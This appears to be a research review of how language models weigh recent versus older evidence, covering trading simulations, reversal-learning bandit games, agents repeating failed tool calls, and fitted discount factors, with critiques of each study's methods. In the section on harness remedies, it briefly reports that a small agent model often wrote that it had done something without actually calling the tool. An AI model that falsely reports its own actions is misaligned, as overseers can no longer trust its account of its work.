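In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models as traders in a simulated market. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout. The traders nevertheless expected recent price changes to continue. In their short-term forecasts, the latest price change had a weight of 0.212, compared with 0.103 for the change two rounds earlier.

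These weights show that recent changes had more influence, but they don't by themselves show that the traders made an error. The traders earned a bonus for predicting the actual market price, and if other traders chase rising prices, a rise may well continue for a while. Ouyang and Sui found that prices tended to rise after rounds in which buy orders exceeded sell orders, so traders could partly predict price changes.

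The size of the resulting bubbles varied widely between models. When every trader used GPT-4o mini, the average squared gap between the price and the true value was 106, or a typical gap of about 10 on a share worth 14. The average squared gap was 0.001 with DeepSeek V3. It was 114 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but 0.05 with the later Llama 3.3 70B.

In similar experiments, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually traded close to the true value and most forecast prices better than people did. GPT-4o mini, which supplies half of the model data in Horowitz and Plonsky's study, may therefore be unusually reactive.

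### Reacting to news

Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 forecasting questions, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts. In one example, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on a given day, but reversed its prediction after reading headlines about record highs. They call this recency bias and give examples of it, but do not measure how often it happens.

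The accuracy results are mixed. When given news, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment questions, while GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance. GPT-5 did at least as well with news as without it in all six subject areas. Each area had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a score by 4 percentage points.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found the opposite error in small models, which often moved their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. They gave the models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with and without a relevant news item, and compared the change in the models' forecasts with the change in the site's crowd forecast.

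One of the two measures may have hidden small updates, because models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. A move from 60% to 65%, which might be a sensible response to minor news, cannot be recorded on that scale. The crowd may also have been reacting to other news that the models did not see.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models revise risk estimates for intensive-care patients. The models responded more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matching signs of improvement. With the current evidence held fixed, raising a model's earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised its new estimate by 26 percentage points. A model that followed only the latest evidence would have given the same answer whichever earlier estimate it had.

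### Whether newer models do the same

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small, inexpensive models from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Horowitz and Plonsky call for repeated testing as models improve, but no one appears to have published a direct replication of their four games on newer models. In other games, several newer models rarely switch after a loss, which is hard to reconcile with win-stay lose-shift.

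There is some evidence that better models update more sensibly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five model families and found that larger and more capable models changed their beliefs in ways that correlated more closely with what Bayes' rule requires. But a correlation does not show whether the changes are the right size, because it would be perfect even if a model always changed its beliefs by twice as much as it should.

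In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemical and biological experiments in batches, reading the results of each batch before choosing the next. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination.

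A rational agent cannot predict whether it will next revise a belief up or down, because if it could, it would already have made that revision. But in this study, the models' high beliefs tended to fall and their low beliefs tended to rise when results arrived, a sign that the models were revising too far each time. Errors in measuring beliefs can produce the same pattern, but all five models still overreacted after Akke and colleagues corrected for those errors.

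This shows that overreaction to data is not confined to old or small models. It is weaker evidence that models follow the latest outcome, because beliefs moved by far the most after the first batch, when the models had only their background knowledge to weigh against the results. The models also kept choosing experiments similar to those already listed in the prompt, which suggests that older results still influenced them.

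Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found in *FutureSim* that recent models can also be too slow to change their forecasts. Agents received news day by day over three simulated months and could revise their forecasts on 330 questions. When they started with a weak model's poor forecasts, none of the agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, improved them enough to do better than making no forecasts. In a separate test, GPT 5.5 was right on 24.8% of questions when it updated its own forecasts over time, but on 31.2% when it answered each question afresh the day before the outcome.

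Part of that gap may come from which questions the agent revisited rather than how it weighed the evidence. An agent with hundreds of open questions has to choose among them, whereas the fresh test prompted it about each one separately. But Goel and colleagues also noticed that agents with notes from earlier days often kept a reasonable forecast when a search returned weak or outdated evidence. Without those notes, they might have moved too far towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

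Differences in what the prompts contain may therefore explain some of the disagreement. Horowitz and Plonsky's models read past choices and payoffs, and those of Akke and colleagues read past experimental results, but neither group started from a stated estimate. The agents in FutureSim could see their previous forecasts, and the medical models were given an earlier risk judgment. A model may update less when it sees a written estimate than when it sees only a list of raw outcomes. The small models tested by Yuan and colleagues do not fit this explanation, since they underreacted without seeing any earlier forecast.

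## The view that models stick to earlier choices

According to the opposite view, a language model settles on an option early and rarely switches because of later failures. Such an agent would keep using the currency converter after the failure on call 21, and perhaps after many more. The best evidence comes from two studies by the same three researchers, who tested newer models than Horowitz and Plonsky did.

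### Two planets with fixed odds

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a planet game, with 200 games of 100 trials in each condition. In one version, each planet held gold on 25% of visits. The models nearly always tried Planet X first and soon settled on one planet. At the least random output setting, they chose the same planet in at least 80% of trials in 90 to 97% of games, depending on the model. They changed planets after only 3 to 9% of losses. People in a similar game divided their choices about evenly.

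The delta rule can produce this behaviour. Suppose a player starts with an estimate of zero for both planets and always picks the planet with the higher estimate. Finding something raises that planet's estimate above zero, and an empty visit moves it back towards zero but never below. The player therefore stays permanently on the first planet where it finds something.

In this version, neither planet is better, and every way of choosing yields gold 25% of the time on average. Staying therefore does no worse than switching, so the result is not perseveration.

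In the other version, Planet X held gold on 75% of visits and Planet Y on 25%. At the least random setting, the models chose X on 95 to 98% of trials. Wang and colleagues criticise the models for rarely re-checking Y, but a player who knew the odds would expect to find gold 75 times, and at their better settings all three models came within about two finds of that. Because the odds never changed, staying with the same planet after a loss was usually right. The models also tended to try X first, so the experiment does not show whether they would have left a poor first choice for a better one.

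Making the output more random did not make switching better directed. At the most random setting, Gemini 2.5 left its planet after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins, and it found gold only 50 times in 100.

The fitted learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.33. The fit also estimated an *inverse temperature*, which is zero for a player who chooses at random and higher for one who more reliably picks the planet with the higher estimated value. Wang and colleagues capped this number at 5, and nearly every fit ended up at the cap. If the fit counts a find as 1, a player with an inverse temperature of 5 picks a planet valued at 0.25 over one valued at zero only 78% of the time. The models stayed with the same planet after more than 90% of losses, so the fitted rule seems to leave something out, such as a habit of repeating the last choice whatever its estimated value. Wang and colleagues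 suggest adding such a habit to the fit.

### A game in which the odds reverse

A game with changing odds is a better test, because a player that stays with one option too long does worse. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on games of 250 trials. On each trial, the model chose between two planets, labelled E and V, and won or lost 100 coins. The prompt included all past choices and results, along with a warning that the better planet might change several times and that even the better planet sometimes loses coins.

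The game has three hidden states. In one, planet E wins 80% of the time and planet V 20%. In another, these odds are reversed. In the third, each planet wins half the time.

Every game starts with E as the better planet. The state changes once the player has picked the better planet in at least seven of their last ten choices within that state, or after 16 trials if they have not reached that threshold. When the planets are equal, the program instead counts choices of the planet that was worse before the tie.

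Under the fixed schedule, the states cycle from E better to equal to V better and back to E better. Under the random schedule, the next state is equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 games under each schedule.

| Player and schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration, in trials | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
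| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models stayed after more than 93% of wins. A player that followed the last payoff would also do that, but it would leave after every loss, and none of these models left nearly that often.

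The perseveration figures can include correct choices, so DeepSeek's average of 27 under the random schedule does not mean 27 wrong choices in a row. No state lasts more than 16 trials, but the count begins when a state changes and stops only when the player first leaves the previously better planet, even if the state has changed again by then. For example, a player that never leaves E chooses it through all 16 trials of a state in which V is better, and the count continues into the next state, where E may be the right choice again.

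The random schedule adds a second problem, because E can be the better planet, then equal to V, then better again. The published definition counts choosing E in that last state as perseveration, even though E is the correct choice. The transition rules imply that this sequence occurs in a quarter of the cases that enter the average, but it never occurs under the fixed schedule.

This may explain a result that Wang and colleagues find striking. Under the random schedule, perseveration rose, but the models lost fewer coins by choosing the worse planet in the trials after a change. The expected loss fell by about a fifth for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. If a quarter of the changes were not real reversals, the loss would fall by roughly that much even if the models learned in the same way.

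DeepSeek won 84 times under the fixed schedule, which is fewer than it would have won by guessing randomly (125 on average) or by choosing the same planet throughout (about 100 to 115). It may have learned so slowly that it moved to the better planet just before the odds turned again, which can produce fewer wins than not learning at all.

### When staying after a loss is right

A low lose-shift rate is an error only if the losses were good reasons to switch. In a simpler game without the equal state, one planet would win 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these win rates would have a 1 in 10 chance of swapping after each trial.

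After a long run of wins, an ideal learner is about 87% sure that it has chosen the better planet. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so one loss lowers this to 63%, or 60% after allowing for a possible swap before the next trial. A second loss in a row lowers it to 28%. The learner should therefore stay after one loss and switch planets after two in a row.

A learner that has just started should respond differently to the same loss. One win raises its confidence that it chose the better option from 50% to 80%, or 74% after allowing for a possible swap. A loss then lowers that confidence to 42%, so the learner should switch at once.

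By a rough calculation, an ideal learner in this simplified game switches after about half of its losses. People switched about that often, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 switched less often, and DeepSeek switched far less often. The calculation is rough because the real game also includes the equal state, in which neither choice is wrong.

The right lose-shift rate also depends on how fast the environment changes. If a currency converter's reliability were constant and its failures independent, an agent that never switched after a failure would do better than a person who switched after every second one.

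### Comparing the models with people

The human figures come from an online experiment by Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*. It used the same odds and the same rule for ending a state as the experiment with models, and it also warned players that the odds would change. But people chose between a circle and a square and had to remember past results, while the models could read all of them.

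Schaaf and colleagues analyzed data from 47 people after excluding others, including anyone who chose the better option less than 55% of the time. If the comparison with the models uses the same group, it compares unfiltered models with people selected partly for adapting well. DeepSeek under the fixed schedule would have fallen below the 55% cutoff.

Gemini 3 Flash won almost as often as people did under the random schedule, though it switched after a loss less than half as often. It switched too rarely, but it may have made up for this by wasting fewer trials on random changes. In the fitted models, people's choices followed their estimates much more loosely than Gemini's did, so some of their switches were probably mistakes.

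The fits also suggest that models can stick to earlier choices for different reasons. DeepSeek's estimates barely moved after losses, whereas Gemini 3 Flash learned about equally from wins and losses but nearly always chose the planet with the higher estimate.

A third possible cause, according to Wang and colleagues, is that Gemini and GPT-5.2 seemed to treat a win on one planet as strong evidence against the other. They argue that this drives the two estimates apart and makes it harder for the models to switch later. But the same habit makes a loss on one planet count in favour of the other, which closes the gap faster. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* draws the opposite conclusion from human reversal games, that updating both options helps a player respond quickly to a change. This habit is therefore a weak explanation for why models stick to earlier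 choices, unless something else prevents them from learning from losses.

Models do not seem to stick to earlier choices in every task where the rules change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players match cards by colour, shape or number and work out the current rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect". The rule changes without notice after enough correct matches. A Gemini model and OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest median scores, which would be hard to achieve while sticking to old rules.

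The difference may lie in how much a player can learn from one failure. In card sorting, a player that knows the rule and hears "incorrect" can be sure that the rule has changed, but in the planet game even the right choice loses one time in five. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which players learn whether to answer left or right to each of four invented words, until all the correct answers reverse at once. Players can always recognize a wrong answer by its payoff of zero, so a player that understands the structure can change all four responses after one error. People and language models behaved similarly in the experiment.

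### Repeating a failed call by copying it

Agents can also get stuck by copying failed calls from their prompt. *Feedback That Backfires*, by Esmail Gumaan, separates this copying from the effect of the error message. The main measure is the *corrective gain*:

corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the failure is in the prompt) − log P(failed call, after)

Here P is the probability that the model writes that exact call, and log is the natural logarithm. A positive gain means that recording the failure made a repeat less likely, as harness designers would hope. The average gain was negative in all six models tested. It averaged −17.4, or roughly a 2.8-fold rise in the odds of each word or word fragment in the call.

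To find the cause, Gumaan added a third prompt containing the failed call followed by a neutral reply such as "Call recorded." The copying part is the rise in log probability from the original prompt to this one, since the new prompt shows the call but not its outcome. The meaning part is the further change when the real error message replaces the neutral reply. The two parts add up to the negative of the corrective gain.

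For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying part was 11.67 and the meaning part was 2.24, giving a corrective gain of −13.91. Across the experiments, the wording of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect. In the tool-calling tests, the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, possibly because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second set of tests, on repairing short programs, error messages discouraged repeats a little, but copying far outweighed them.

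An easier measure compares four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, it also became more likely, but by much less.

Recency explains little of this. When Gumaan moved the failed call in two of the models to before several successful calls, the log probability of a repeat fell by only 0.88. Recording the same failure twice raised it by 3.33. For these models, repeated failure makes another repeat more likely, the opposite of what any of the learning rules above would predict.

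### Which remedies worked

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks on its own, always choosing the most probable next word. The table compares six versions of the harness.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
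| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |
| Uses both the description and the block | 7% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Blocking the exact call clearly reduced repetition. The description seemed to help too, but there were so few tasks that the difference could be chance. In the separate probability tests, the description removed 76% of the harmful effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text rather than from a better explanation.

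Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. In one case, when the block stopped the model from repeating a bad call, the model added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument. The model also often wrote that it had done something instead of calling the tool. An instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 but had no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan does not offer a firm explanation.

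The six models were tiny by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Within each model family, the larger version copied less. A line through the six results would reach zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against using it as a forecast. The experiment gives a clear account of how very small agents get stuck, but it does not establish that the models behind today's leading agents do the same.

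### Imitating earlier moves

Some evidence suggests that larger models behave similarly. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini in eight environments, including mazes, games and online tasks. It uses the term *conversational inertia* for a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies. When the open models wrote a new reply, they gave extra attention to the words at the same position in their previous replies, a pattern consistent with copying.

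Agents with their full history did worse on average than agents that saw only the last six rounds. Qwen3-8B's average score was 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with six rounds. The best method let the history grow to twelve rounds, cut it back to the latest one, and then let it grow again. Qwen3-8B scored 68.9 with this method. GPT-4o mini scored 64.6 with the full history, 66.0 with six rounds, and 71.1 with the best method.

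These averages alone do not show that imitation was the problem, because cutting the history also shortens the prompt and removes old results. Losing those results sometimes mattered, since in two of the eight environments GPT-4o mini did clearly better with the full history than with only the last six rounds.

Wan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a maze experiment. They started agents from the same position with four earlier moves already in the prompt. These moves either led sensibly towards that position (left, left, up, up) or went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Agents with the back-and-forth history did much worse over the next 60 steps, although the maze and the best route were the same.

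Showing only the last six rounds did not solve this. The planted moves soon dropped out of the prompt, but by then the agent had made similar moves, which kept the pattern there. With the back-and-forth start, the six-round method scored 3.1, compared with 32.8 for the method that periodically cut the history to one round. A harness that shows only recent results can therefore preserve an old habit, because it also shows the actions that led to those results, and those actions can repeat the habit.

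Wan and colleagues also trained the two open models to prefer the moves they made with a shorter history. With the periodic cuts, this training raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 3.6 points but Llama's by only 0.6. The researchers say they have not proved that the attention pattern causes the failures.

### Earlier verdicts without outcomes

A model might also stick to its earlier judgments. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with scripted answers. These answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split. The models never learned whether an earlier answer had been right, so the experiment tests consistency, not learning from outcomes.

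The reported scores do not support Temkit's conclusion that the history pulls answers towards whichever verdict is more common in it. Each score is the probability of a target answer with the history minus its probability without the history. After a history of mostly "no", the target is "no" and the score averaged −0.113, so the models said "no" about 11 percentage points less often than they did without the history. They said "yes" about 5 points more often after a history of mostly "yes", and "no" about 10 points less often after a balanced history.

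All three histories therefore moved the models towards "yes", and a history of mostly "no" moved them furthest. In the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected several rude comments ten times out of ten when given them alone, but approved them ten times out of ten after a series of mostly negative verdicts. If the models had been sticking to their earlier judgments, a history of mostly "no" would have moved them towards "no".

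Temkit also reports that the position of earlier verdicts makes no difference, which would count against a recency effect, but its test had little chance of detecting one. Two models saw five mostly negative verdicts at the start, at the end or spread through a conversation with 50 verdicts, the rest of which were balanced. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. The models also averaged about −0.38 on the same questions when all 50 verdicts were balanced, so these five verdicts seem to have had almost no effect in any position.

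## The view that models discount old evidence in an orderly way

A third view, between the other two, is that a language model uses all the outcomes in its prompt, but each one loses weight at a steady rate as newer ones arrive. The model then updates much as a Bayesian with a short memory would. Researchers can fit this rule, the discounted count, by estimating a discount factor for each model. A model with a low factor would behave almost as if it followed only the latest outcome, while a single failure after a long run of successes would hardly move a model with a factor close to 1.

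### Fitting a discount factor to coin flips

Gupta and colleagues showed open-weight models a record of 100 coin flips. The first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the last 50 from one that does so 25% of the time. At each step, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to heads on the next flip. They then fitted a discount factor, which sets how quickly older flips lose weight in the count, to those probabilities. Ordinary counting, which weights all flips equally, produced a curve of roughly the right shape but did not explain the models' predictions, while a factor below 1 fitted some of them almost perfectly.

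| Model | Fitted discount factor | Effective memory, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

The discounting that Gupta and colleagues describe as slight is slight only in the last three models. For half of the models in the table, the factor is below 0.5, so the latest flip outweighs all earlier flips together and the side that came up last always has the higher count.

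Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, lowered the factor for Gemma and Llama but raised it for Mistral. Three pairs of models are too few to show what instruction tuning usually does.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor starting beliefs. Before seeing any coin flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the models without instruction tuning, which mostly still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but some error remained after 100.

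Starting beliefs can't easily explain that remaining error, because the fitted rule discounts them too. At a factor of 0.31, they keep less than 1% of their weight after four flips, and even at 0.91 they keep less than 1% after 50.

### Dice and shifting averages

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) extended the method to two other tasks with 100 observations each. In one, a loaded die favoured one face for the first 50 trials and a different face from trial 51. In the other, the models received numbers scattered around an average that dropped from 2 to −2 at the same point. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction tuning.

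In this version of the rule, the learner raises its old beliefs to the power of the discount factor before adding each new observation. Suppose its old beliefs make one average four times as likely as another. With a factor of 0.5, that ratio shrinks to two, the square root of four. For the die, this shrinks the six counts, much as the discounted count shrinks successes and failures.

Zhang and colleagues chose the factor that minimized the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the rule's over all 100 trials. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Every fitted factor was below 1, and instruction-tuned models had lower factors.

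Zhang and colleagues then split the error into two parts: the model's divergence from its best-fitting rule, and that rule's divergence from the true probabilities. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total, so they conclude that the models update competently but discount older evidence.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second part, the gap between the rule and the truth, does not involve the model. If the model differs from the rule by 0.1 and the rule differs from the truth by 0.9, the first part is 10% of the total. If the rule differed from the truth by only 0.1, the same gap between model and rule would be half of the total. A sudden change in the middle of the sequence guarantees that the rule will predict badly for a while, which makes the first part a smaller share of the total. Comparing the rule's fit with that of rival rules would be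 a better test.

Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting as a Feature*, go further and claim that models forget at rates similar to people's. Their experiments do not support this claim. They test a self-correction method on question answering, mathematics and code, and report no fitted forgetting rates or human data.

### How much forgetting is best

A fixed discount factor, like a fixed learning rate, trades accuracy while the environment is stable against speed of adaptation after it changes. The best value depends on how often the environment changes.

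Suppose a success rate jumps by an amount D about once every T outcomes. Let v be the variance of a single outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, and let a be the learning rate, 1 − g. As long as a is small, random luck adds about va/2 to the average squared error, and slow adjustment adds about D²/(2aT). Their sum is smallest when

a = D/√(vT).

In the coin experiment, D is 0.5, v is 0.1875 and there is one change in 100 flips. The best learning rate is therefore about 0.115, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.88. If such changes were 100 times rarer, coming once in 10,000 flips, the best factor would be about 0.99 and the best memory would be ten times as long.

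By this standard, the three models with the highest factors discounted old evidence by about the right amount for the sequence they saw, but the lowest factor, 0.31, was far too low. By a rough calculation, the average squared error over the 100 flips is about 0.03 with a factor of 0.88, 0.07 with no forgetting, and 0.10 with a factor of 0.31. A learner with the lowest factor would therefore have done better by forgetting nothing, even though the coin changed halfway through.

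### Keeping a long memory until something changes

An agent rarely knows how often its tools change, so it cannot work out the best discount factor in advance. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that methods that discount old data or keep only a recent window have settings that depend on this knowledge. Methods that restart when they detect a change can work without it.

Their own method also runs episodes at regular intervals in which it acts at random, and it uses the results only to look for changes. A good learner seldom tries options it rates as poor, so without these episodes it could miss an improvement in one of them. An agent that has dropped a tool after a failure faces the same problem.

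*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) describes a program that keeps two estimates for each option. One uses the option's whole history, and the other discounts older results by a factor of 0.995 per round, which gives it a memory of about 200 rounds. At first, only the full-history estimate affects the program's choices. The discounted estimate can also affect them once an option's results provide enough evidence of a change.

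The evidence that a tool's success rate has changed is a weighted average of ratios, one for each of several possible moments of change. Each ratio divides the probability of the results under two separate success rates, one before the change and one after, by their probability under a single constant rate. The evidence starts at 1. If a tool succeeds twenty times and then fails once, it falls to about 0.54, so the results still favour a constant rate. With two tools and a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, the threshold for declaring a change is 40, and the tool would have to fail seven times in a row to reach it.

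In 1,820 simulated settings that never changed, the program permitted forgetting for only one option in total. Its average loss per round, compared with always choosing the best option, was 0.012, versus 0.029 for the same program without the evidence requirement. In settings that did change, requiring evidence cut the loss from 0.054 to 0.039 in one set of simulations but raised it from 0.141 to 0.153 in another. Waiting for proof of a change increases the loss when changes are frequent or large enough that the program should have reacted at once.

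People seem able to adjust how much they learn from a surprise. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes an experiment by Nassar and colleagues (2019) in which the learning rate rose with the size of the surprise when surprises signalled lasting changes, but fell when they were isolated outliers. A learner with a constant discount factor treats both cases alike.

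Transformers can also learn to do more than discount old evidence. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule linking inputs to outputs switched somewhere between the tenth and the twentieth. The networks came close to the ideal Bayesian method, which makes a prediction for each possible switch point and weights it by how well that switch point explains the data. They also began to hedge their predictions before the switch, because they had learned when a switch could occur.

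In another version, the new rule was roughly the reverse of the old one, and the network had information about when the switch would happen. It used the old examples to work out the new rule, whereas a discounting learner would have given them less weight. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) shows that a related kind of network can learn how strongly to favour recent inputs. Both studies concern networks built or trained for changing sequences, so they don't establish what general language models do.

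### Why a change in the sequence affects the fit

Both of the main studies fitted discount factors only to sequences that contain a change. In such a sequence, any learner that adapts will appear to discount. For example, a learner that counts every flip equally but starts afresh when the coin changes ends the 100 flips with an estimate near 0.25, while ordinary counting ends near 0.5. Fitting only a discount factor to this learner's estimates would therefore give a value below 1, even though the learner never discounts anything while the coin stays the same.

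By a rough calculation, the fit would give this learner a factor of about 0.9. The values for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct are close to that, so they cannot show whether these models discount steadily or detect changes.

The low factors are harder to explain this way. With a factor of 0.31, an estimate would typically be about 0.92 after a head and 0.23 after a tail, even during the stable first half. A learner that restarted only after a real change would not swing so widely, so the models with low factors probably do rely on very few flips.

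*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer stable period. Llama-3.2-1B read 1,000 random numbers with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, after which the average jumped to 700. The average of the model's predictions quickly moved to the new level, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens (the units of text a model reads) to return to normal.

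A single discount factor can produce both speeds, so they need not mean two separate memories. When the old numbers retain 1% of the total weight, the estimated average is 4 points too low, while the estimated standard deviation is about 8% too high. Matching the timing would require a factor of roughly 0.97 or 0.98, which implies a much longer memory than any in the coin experiment. The models and tasks differ, but a model that kept a longer memory in stable settings would give this result.

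Sarfati and colleagues also tested sequences with several switches and report meta-in-context learning, in which a model gets better at learning from its prompt as the prompt goes on. A constant discount factor does not account for this improvement.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes another form of discounting, in which the evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would count as 10 and 10,000 would count as 100. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the total could never exceed ten examples' worth. A long, consistent track record would therefore keep making an agent more confident under the first rule well after it had stopped doing so under the second.

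### The objection from exchangeability

Steady discounting makes the order of outcomes matter, so in a stationary setting with independent outcomes it breaks exchangeability and cannot be exact Bayesian updating. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested a related requirement, called the *martingale property*, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

The idea is that a model cannot learn anything from data it has made up. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.7, then generates more flips itself, adds them to the record and predicts again. Any one invented sequence may push the prediction up or down, but the average prediction over many sequences should still be 0.7.

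When given 50 real coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models passed, with GPT-4 as the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test written in ordinary language about patients' symptoms and diseases.

A learner that steadily discounts old evidence still passes the test, at least for coin flips, so steady discounting does not explain these failures. If the learner estimates the chance of heads at 0.7 and has a learning rate of 0.3, an invented head raises the estimate to 0.79 and an invented tail lowers it to 0.49. Since the learner invents heads 70% of the time, the average is 0.7 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is again 0.7. Models that fail must also be departing from Bayesian updating in some other way.

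Falck and colleagues also measured whether the models became more certain as the number of real flips grew. A Bayesian learner does, but a learner with a constant discount factor stops gaining certainty once there are more flips than it can remember. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would. Mistral-7B came close to the Bayesian rate, which is hard to reconcile with the discount factor of 0.69 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to it. That factor implies a memory of about three flips, too short to keep gaining certainty from dozens. The two studies used different prompts, but Mistral-7B may use a longer memory when the coin does not change.

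Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating but argue for judging these effects by how much they harm predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 outcomes from a stationary yes-or-no process and compared the models' predictions of the next outcome with those of a Bayesian predictor. The 7-billion-parameter model's predictions were worse by 0.020 bits, and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 0.011 bits. For comparison, a fair coin flip carries one bit of information.

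If steady discounting caused all of that loss, the factors would be roughly 0.95 and 0.97. If other errors caused part of it, the factors would be even closer to 1. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the predictions over many orderings of the same outcomes, about nine tenths of the gap disappeared, so most of the gap comes from order. But averaging would also remove the effect of a preference for early outcomes, so this does not show that the models favoured recent ones.

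### Whether attention predicts good updating

The two main studies differ on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its prompt. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's attention to a block of flips and the quality of its estimate (0.02 for one coin and −0.03 for the other). Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B on the die task, meaning that predictions were closer to the fitted rule when the model attended more to past rolls. They nevertheless describe attention and the quality of updating as decoupled in their list of contributions.

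The measures differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues compared each estimate with a Bayesian estimate that does not discount old evidence, while Zhang and colleagues used the best-fitting discounted rule. The second correlation also covers successive steps of one task, so it could arise just because both quantities change as the record grows. Neither study tested whether altering a model's attention changes its updating.

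### What a stationary sequence would show

A direct test would fit the discount factor to 100 flips of a single coin. Gupta and colleagues gave models such sequences but measured only the remaining error, not the factor. If Gemma-2-2B-Instruct still had a factor near 0.31, its short memory would be fixed, and clearly a mistake in that setting. If the factor rose towards 1, the model would be adjusting its memory to the evidence.

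Zhang and colleagues limited their search to discount factors of 1 or less, so even a model that weighs all evidence equally could get a factor below 1 if its predictions were slightly noisy. Researchers would have to allow for this, and could check for it by applying the same fit to simulated models that weigh all evidence equally and have a similar amount of noise.

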